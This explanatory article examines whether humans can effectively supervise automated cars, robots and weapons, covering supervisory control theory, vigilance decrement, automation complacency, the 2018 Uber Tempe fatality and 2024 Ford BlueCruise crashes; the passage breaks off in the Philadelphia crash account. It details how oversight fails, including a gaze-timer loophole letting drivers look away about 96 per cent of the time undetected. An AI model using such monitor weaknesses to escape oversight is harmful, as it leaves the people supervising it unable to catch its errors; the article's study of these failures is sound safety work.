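# Human supervision of physical AI systems: do operators have the time, information and authority to intervene?

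## What does it mean to supervise a machine that acts by itself?

Human supervision of physical AI systems means assigning a person to watch a car, robot, aircraft or weapon that acts by itself, and to step in when it makes a mistake. Companies and armies rely on this supervision, and lawmakers often require it. The supervisor may be anyone from the owner of a new car to a soldier at an air-defence console. An intervention is any act by a supervisor that changes what the machine does, such as braking, steering, stopping it or refusing approval.

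Suppose a warehouse runs twenty delivery robots at night, and one woman watches them from an office upstairs, with a wall of camera feeds and a stop button for each robot. A worker steps out from behind a rack, two metres ahead of a robot moving at two metres per second, and the robot's software does not recognise him. The robot will reach him in one second. The picture reaches her screen about three tenths of a second late, and she happens to be looking at another aisle. The robot hits the man before she finds the right button, although she is awake, trained and willing to press it. The company's paperwork names her as the person responsible for safety, but she does not have enough time to prevent the collision.

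### From doing to watching

Engineers call supervising a machine that acts by itself "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, says that in the strict sense, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring the world, acting on it and measuring the result, as cruise control does with a car's speed. The name comes from the way a manager supervises office staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the detailed actions and report back a summary.

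The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring, almost without delay. After intervening, the supervisor usually goes back to instructing the computer, while learning feeds into planning at much longer intervals. In *Automation*, a short essay, Sheridan adds diagnosing the problem as a step between monitoring and intervening. The extra step matters because a person can see that something is wrong well before knowing what to do about it.

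The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the closing doors. Supervision works here because the operator sees the passenger directly, knows what the doors are about to do, and has a working button and a second or two to press it. The woman in the warehouse has the same kind of button but almost none of the information or time that the lift operator has.

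Handing the work to a machine also changes what the person knows. Someone who steers a car can use her own steering command to predict what the car should do next, so she notices at once if it does something else. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) uses this to explain why passengers get motion sickness but drivers rarely do. A supervisor, like a passenger, has no command of her own to compare with the car's motion. Sheridan and Hennessy describe her work as changing from continuous and physical to intermittent and mostly mental. Decades of vigilance research have found that people are bad at staying alert through long stretches of such work.

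Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that no supervisor can follow everything in a complex system. They said a good design would provide exactly the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form, along with alerts to failures and suggestions for action. The alerts are the weak point, because a machine can raise an alarm only about a fault it detects. When the warehouse robot fails to recognise the worker, it raises no alarm because its software registers the aisle as empty. A human supervisor is needed most during this kind of silent failure, an error that the machine neither detects nor reports.

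### Who has to watch the road

For cars, an industry standard defines who must supervise. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). PAVE's one-page chart, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), summarizes what the levels require of the person. At Levels 0 to 2, the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the person must drive when the feature requests it. Features at Levels 4 and 5 never require anyone to take over.

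The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so a single car can move between them within one trip. A driver might have to watch the road constantly in town and then be free to look away in a motorway jam.

The standard also defines a "role" as what the design expects of a person, regardless of what that person is doing. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver", in SAE International's words. This is sensible for a classification, but it means that "Level 2" specifies who has the duty to watch and does not show whether anyone is watching. The standard also does not address the empirical question of whether people can perform that duty.

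### What each supervisor can see and do

The driver of a car with partial automation (Level 2) sees the road directly and has all the controls. In the J3016 role table, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the system disengages immediately when the driver wants it to. Few other supervisors have so much power over their machine. But the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Most people take on this job by buying a car, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that they do it without strong training or a clear definition of the role.

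ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) calls the person in the driver's seat during conditional automation (Level 3) a fallback-ready user. This user may be reading, and may not have looked at the road for twenty minutes, when a takeover request, the signal to resume control, hands over the whole driving task. If the user does not respond, the car may fall back on a crude measure such as stopping in its lane, an example from the standard. On a motorway, that leaves a stationary car in moving traffic. High automation (Level 4) does not need this user, because the vehicle must itself reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, when it cannot continue.

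A safety driver in a test vehicle has the same view and pedals as a Level 2 driver, but is also trained and paid. The main difference is the vehicle, which developers often intend to run eventually without a driver. The safety driver has to catch its errors, including those the developers have not yet found.

*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) notes that the 2021 revision of J3016 added terms for two more jobs, both done far from the vehicle. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link, watching the road through cameras with some latency, the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about 1.4 metres during a tenth of a second of latency. A remote assistant gives advice or answers questions while the vehicle drives itself. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues'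 report on a 2025 research seminar, describes a typical arrangement in which one person is responsible for a fleet but does not watch it continuously. The vehicles pass critical situations to that person, who can choose a route, call in a response team or put a vehicle into a safe state. The vehicle makes every decision that cannot wait. The remote assistant can therefore help a car that has noticed it is stuck, but the system is not designed to let them intervene in a failure at speed that the car does not report.

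How closely operators supervise robots varies a great deal. The operator of an industrial robot cell, the guarded area in which a robot works, can usually see the machine and reach an emergency stop. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) presents a system in which the robot moves to the next step only after the operator has validated the last one. The operator can also have a step repeated or take manual control at any point. Other operators mostly let the robots work on their own. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes a trial in a shopping mall where one person monitored several robots that talked to passers-by. The operator rarely took direct control, doing so for example when a customer asked an unexpected question or an obstacle missing from the robot's model blocked its path.

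Weapon operators have the least direct view. In air defence, they typically see symbols that software generates from radar data, so if the software mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile, they see a missile symbol. Depending on the mode, they approve an engagement, veto it or order the system to hold fire. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory has described how automation turned these crews from traditional operators into supervisors of automated processes.

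### Approving, watching and reviewing

These jobs also differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. PetroWiki gives a revised version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, with eight steps. At the fifth step, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At the sixth, it performs the action unless the human disapproves. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the human.

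Inattention has opposite effects depending on whether a machine acts only if its supervisor approves or acts unless its supervisor objects. If the machine needs approval, a distracted supervisor brings it to a halt, which interrupts production but is usually safe in a robot cell. A machine that the supervisor can only veto carries on when the supervisor is distracted. Most of the dangerous cases involve a veto, because nobody can approve every small action, such as each turn of a steering wheel.

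People in the field call approval "human in the loop", and watching with the power to stop "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that placing a human in, on or next to a loop reveals little about what that human controls. Approval in particular can be empty. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems in which a person is there to tick a box and the design gives that person's judgment no weight. A bolting operator who validates four hundred good steps in a row may be close to merely ticking a box by the end of a shift, even if the system diagram shows a human approving every step.

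The third arrangement is to review the machine's actions afterwards. This suits a bank, which can catch a fraudulent payment the next day and reverse it. Manheim and Homewood's main test is whether anyone can undo the act or repair its consequences; if not, a review can only help to prevent the next one. It can't help a person who has already been hurt, but prevention is still worthwhile, and investigations of near misses with robots and cars work in this way.

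The same paper distinguishes control from oversight, two words that laws and standards often use interchangeably. Control is operational, taking effect before or during the machine's work to prevent failures. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid them, and it prevents harm only where it can trigger a control. A speed limiter in the warehouse robot is a control that needs no person, while a monthly review of the incident log is oversight. The woman upstairs performs oversight in real time, and her stop button is the control. If the button were disconnected, she could only watch, even though her job title and formal duties would stay the same.

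### What supervision needs in order to work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this it derives four conditions, all of which a supervisor must meet.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button can provide it. A broken stop button is what they call a pseudo-option, and so is a working one in an organisation that ignores the person who presses it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation for the purpose, including what the machine is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which requires being awake and able to keep paying attention. Their example of its absence is a job watching a fleet of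 autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. On their account the fault lies in the job, and telling the person to concentrate would not fix it. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose manager counts every stop as lost production may want to keep the machine running instead.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* has a shorter list of requirements: "sufficient information, time, training and authority". It partly overlaps with the first list. Information is the same as epistemic access. Authority is the permission to act, which is one half of causal power; the other half is equipment that responds to commands. Sterz and colleagues do not make time a condition, but they explain that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that a person with only a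 split second to override the machine has no causal power. The woman in the warehouse therefore lacked knowledge and power as well as time.

Training does not correspond to any one of the four conditions because it supports them all, and Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition for a similar reason. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised a mobile robot and placed waypoints to redirect it. Novices stepped in early, while intermediates and experts waited until the robot had run into obstacles. The experts then steered it away from them, but the other two groups often placed their waypoints badly and caused detours. Training seems to help, but expertise had a modest effect on where people intervened. It explained about 7 per cent of the variation, while the type of scenario explained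 about 27 per cent (both figures are partial eta squared, which sets the other factors aside).

Stanford's list omits self-control and intentions. A person with information, time, training and authority can still be exhausted at four in the morning, so the longer list from Sterz and colleagues is safer to check a real job against. But Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, which a safety engineer would want to know for a given car or robot.

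They argue that their first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so someone who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not responsible for preventing it, whatever their contract says. People in that position seem to feel this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a choice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say oversight fails most critically when a person carries the responsibility without the means to prevent harm, while everyone else believes that a human is in control. Courts do not always apply the philosophers' conditions when they assign responsibility.

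### Why motion is harder to supervise than text

A person can read what a text-writing system produces before it has any effect. A robot or a car, as Stanford Law School points out, may already have acted on an error by the time anyone could look at it. The difference is one of degree, since a software agent that deletes a database has also acted, but much software work can wait for review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's five steps to people who supervise AI coding agents, where an intervention can be as mild as revising the instructions. Supervisors of code tend to lack understanding rather than time. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can usefully oversee code changes in real time, because even the developers often cannot tell what a change will do; oversight has to rely on testing before release. In the warehouse, anyone who saw the man in front of the robot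 would have understood at once, but there was no time to intervene.

Physical machines are also harder to stop safely than text generators, which can halt mid-sentence without hurting anyone. A robot arm with a heavy load needs some distance to come to rest, a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres for each second the supervisor hesitates, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. For vehicles, the seminar group that Langer and colleagues report on therefore asked whether a safe state exists and whether the supervisor can bring it about unconditionally. If either answer is no, a supervisor with a stop button has to choose between the danger of stopping and the danger of continuing, perhaps within a second.

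## Why do people stop noticing when a machine usually works?

A supervisor can intervene in time only if she is paying attention when the machine starts to fail. This is hard because most supervised machines work properly nearly all the time. People detect rare signals less reliably than common ones, and they get worse at it during a long watch. Each uneventful hour also gives the supervisor more reason to trust the machine, so her attention moves to her phone, the radio or her own thoughts. And because she seldom does the machine's work herself, she gets worse at doing it. When the machine fails, she may be slow to notice and clumsy in taking over.

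### Watching for rare signals

Systematic research on this problem began during the Second World War. British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, reports that the crews missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why.

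Mackworth built a laboratory version of the radar task, known as the Clock Test, and reported the results in 1948. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly until the end.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. People also catch a larger share of signals when signals are frequent than when they are rare. Volunteers who train with frequent signals do better in later tests than those who train with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test.

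A person can miss a signal because she can't tell it from the background, or because she sees something but decides it isn't enough to report. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. In many vigilance experiments both counts fall together, which suggests that people become more cautious about reporting but can still see the signal as well as before. *Vigilance and Target Detection* says the ability to see the signal seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

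This caution can be rational. Suppose a fraction *p* of events are real signals, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then to report a signal only when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a signal as from an ordinary event. That threshold is 99 if one event in 100 is a signal and 9,999 if one in 10,000 is, so an observer watching for the rarer signal should wait for evidence about a hundred times as strong. For someone supervising a car, a miss is far worse than a needless tap on the brake, which should lower the threshold. But every needless intervention annoys her, and she may go for years without learning how bad a miss can be.

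### Why a better machine is harder to watch

Suppose a driver uses partial automation for 500 hours a year, or about ten hours a week. If the system makes a dangerous error once every 5 hours, she has to correct it about twice a week, and each error reminds her to keep watching. If it makes one every 5,000 hours, she has to correct it about once in ten years, and she may well sell the car before then.

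The more reliable car is still safer. The number of errors that get through is the number the car makes multiplied by the share she misses. If she misses 1 per cent of the first car's 100 errors a year, one gets through each year. The second car makes one error every ten years on average, so fewer get through even if she misses them all.

A car of middling reliability is the most dangerous. If it errs every 50 hours, it makes ten errors a year. If its driver has relaxed enough to miss 20 per cent of them, two go uncorrected, twice as many as with the worst car. These miss rates are invented, but they show how improving a machine can increase harm for a while. This happens whenever the share of errors people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

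Human-factors researchers call the relaxed state complacency, though the word sounds more like an accusation than it should. Gouraud (2017) describes operators of very reliable systems who come to overestimate the system's competence and, without deciding to, put less mental effort into monitoring it. Their minds then wander more easily. Looking less often at something that rarely changes is usually a sensible way to divide attention, but it becomes dangerous when a single miss can kill someone.

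### What drivers do with their attention

Drivers look less at the road and more at the instrument panel and elsewhere when partial automation is on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The difference in where drivers looked was about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect, and it did not vary significantly between simulators and real roads.

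The evidence that drivers take up other tasks, such as texting, is weaker. The effect was large in simulators, but that estimate came from only three samples, and the on-road studies showed no significant effect. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in these studies, so others with null results may have gone unpublished. They found no such signs for the results on where people look.

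Overall, mental workload was about the same in both modes, which suggests that the automation still leaves drivers with work to do. Supervising the system seems to be a different kind of work, at least for people who are new to it. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that when drivers using either kind of automation did something other than drive, their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) was worse than in manual driving.

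An experiment that compares two driving modes can't show how a driver's habits change over months of owning the car. The closest evidence in the 2025 review compares newcomers with experienced users. In one of its studies, only the experienced drivers reported a lower workload with partial automation than without it, and two studies of inexperienced drivers found no difference. Vasta and Biondi suggest that experienced users may turn to other activities because supervising now demands too little of them. That fits with trust growing over time, but people who use these systems a lot may have been more relaxed about them from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same drivers from their first week with the car to separate the two explanations.

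### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation affects skill is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on process plants such as chemical works. Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, check that the automation works, and take over when it doesn't.

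Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a novice. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

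The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible" when a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, who therefore cannot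 check its decisions as it makes them.

The vigilance evidence does not support the word "impossible". A 10 per cent fall in detection over half an hour is serious if each miss could sink a ship, but observers keep most of their ability. The argument that skills fade without practice applies better to a plant operator who never runs the process by hand than to a car owner who still drives herself through town every day. Her steering may stay good while her habit of scanning the motorway for hazards fades.

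Bainbridge's advice on fast failures has held up well. She argued that if a process can go badly wrong within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She also thought automatic systems should make their failures obvious, and that the most successful systems might need the most operator training because their operators get little practice on the job.

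### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in a 1995 experiment on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A person is out of the loop when she no longer follows what an automated system is doing and so is slow to take over. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices, at several levels of automation. When the program failed, people who had worked with more automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide for themselves. They did not report a lower workload, so idleness does not obviously explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People did better at intermediate levels, where they still made some of the choices.

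In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. As automation increased, performance improved in normal operation (+0.51) but got worse after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29), although four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement.

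The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A partially automated car is well past that point, since it chooses its own steering and braking. But only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, which is a weak basis for a design rule. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The measure also covered only complete breakdowns, in which people had to resume the task, and not whether they would notice a silent failure, which is the harder problem for a driver.

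### Does the laboratory resemble the job?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a small task cannot simply be scaled up to a control room. Some vigilance research supports their caution. When experimenters gave people complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources to watch, their detection of signals declined little or not at all, even after several hours, although they still missed many signals. Other experiments with multiple displays found a steeper decline than usual, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

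A 1978 experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a display resembling a future air traffic control screen. Fifty-two people each watched 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals every half-hour. They took longer to detect the signals as the session went on. The problem therefore also occurs on a more realistic display than a pointer on a blank dial, but the signals still came about every three minutes, far more often than a good machine fails.

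*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects more broadly that the field tends to treat the variability of human performance as a fault to control, when it is also an asset that most safety measures depend on. An experiment that counts only misses will not record the times when a person dealt with something nobody had planned for, as safety drivers in test vehicles often do. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) cites an analysis of 159,840 occasions when automation was switched off in test vehicles, about three-quarters of them initiated by people. That shows trained supervisors can stay engaged, at least with prototypes that give them regular reasons to act.

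The same paper argues that driving experiments may make people look better at supervising than they are. The median session lasted 36 minutes, and sessions often included several takeovers, so participants had little chance to become drowsy and plenty of reason to expect trouble. Most experiments also warned the driver. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 people rode in a car on a test track while it appeared to drive itself for up to 14 minutes, then took over before a simulated roadworks zone. Nobody crashed, and the after-effects were smaller than those in simulators. But the car signalled them to take over several seconds before the cones came into view, so the test provides little evidence about how people respond without a warning. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how fast attention fades in varied work and still understate the effect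 of months without a failure.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

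| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
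| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to bicycle, directly in the car's path; a one-second suppression of braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
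| 0.02 | Driving system disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour when it hit her. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg in good time but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

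Uber deliberately suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It gave no alert during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of the impact. In an emergency, Uber's design therefore relied on a person to notice the danger without being told.

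The safety driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and records show that it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

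About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She could respond when the car alerted her to a failure, even though she often looked at her phone during the trip.

### What the operator could have done, and what Uber made likely

The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The car was coming out of a bend when its radar first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might not have seen her immediately. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The NTSB estimated that a driver had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The safety driver looked up about one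 second before impact.

She could therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road, as her training and Uber's ban on phones required. The NTSB named her failure to watch it as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her with a crime. Trust built up over earlier trips fits her behaviour better than Mackworth's decrement does. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Her distraction also began too early for the decrement to explain it well. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash.

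Uber had made that kind of lapse more likely and its consequences worse. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. The change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in each car. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have discouraged the operator from watching television.

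Uber also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In simulations by Volvo, the factory braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, well before the safety driver looked up. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its system. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

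Managers could have found out that safety drivers were using their phones, because every car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Since the checks were so infrequent, more drivers were probably breaking the rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

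The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. One can blame the safety driver for watching a show and also blame Uber for a design in which one person's glance away could be fatal. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe supervising cars over the same few routes, and it should have expected some of them to look away.

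When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second suppression. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the safety driver's help.

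## Can a system that watches the driver keep the driver attentive?

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and warns her if she seems not to be. In 2018, Uber added a camera and chime to monitor its paid test staff. Many carmakers now fit similar systems to the cars they sell to the public, but no employer checks the recordings or dismisses those drivers for using their phones. The systems are fairly good at getting a driver to look up, but much worse at keeping her mind on the road. In early 2024, two Fords hit stopped vehicles in separate crashes eight days apart, killing three people in total. In the last five seconds before each crash, the car's monitoring system classified the driver as attentive.

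### What the sensors measure

The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force that the driver applies to the steering wheel. A driver can produce that force by resting a hand on the wheel while watching a film, or by hanging a weight from the rim. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on the two Ford crashes, describes an earlier system that accepted very little torque. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his trip, and the system had detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

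A camera gives more direct evidence. Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets the driver take her hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, a camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. The software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell, and counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windscreen.

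Five seconds after the driver looks away from the windscreen, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later. If she still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning she can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 kilometres an hour, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings.

Any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and keep repeating this without getting a warning, even though she would be looking away about 96 per cent of the time. At 75 miles (121 kilometres) an hour, the car travels nearly 170 metres each time she looks away.

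The camera also cannot show what the driver is thinking about. A driver may look at the road while planning dinner, or see a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. In a 2018 study cited by the NTSB, Victor and colleagues described drivers who had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel but wrongly expected the automation to respond. Ford also did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature infers drowsiness from irregular steering, so it works only while a person is steering.

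### San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mach-E along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise on. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 miles (120 kilometres) an hour and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

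The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and a driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. But the Ford driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The monitoring system warned him 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds.

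Over the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He looked at the road for one second in total. (One passage of the NTSB report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds for the three glances together, but that is the length of the longest single glance.) The system gave no warning and classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road had reset the timer.

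Glances this short are of little use for spotting unexpected hazards. In a 2019 experiment the NTSB cites, younger participants needed about a quarter of a second of road footage to detect hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older ones about 0.45 seconds. Half of those clips contained a hazard. In a 2022 experiment only 1 per cent did, and participants given a brief view missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards. A look of 0.2 seconds is enough for Ford's timer, but even the younger group in the easier experiment needed longer to reach 80 per cent accuracy.

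A stricter limit on single glances would not have triggered a warning in those last five seconds. None of the driver's looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends for in-car devices. The danger came from the total time he spent looking away, 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and Ford's software did not add the glances up. He told the police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he "was definitely paying attention to the road".

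The car was unlikely to make up for his inattention. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and cause unnecessary braking. The automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of that generation to react to a stopped vehicle at night and at such a speed. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it did not tell them that the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary car at motorway speed. Drivers most need to know about failures of this kind because they happen without warning.

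### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford hands-free with BlueCruise through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 miles (117 kilometres) an hour, where the limit was 45, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

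The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. The driver's blood also contained the active ingredient of cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. The monitoring system could not detect any of this.

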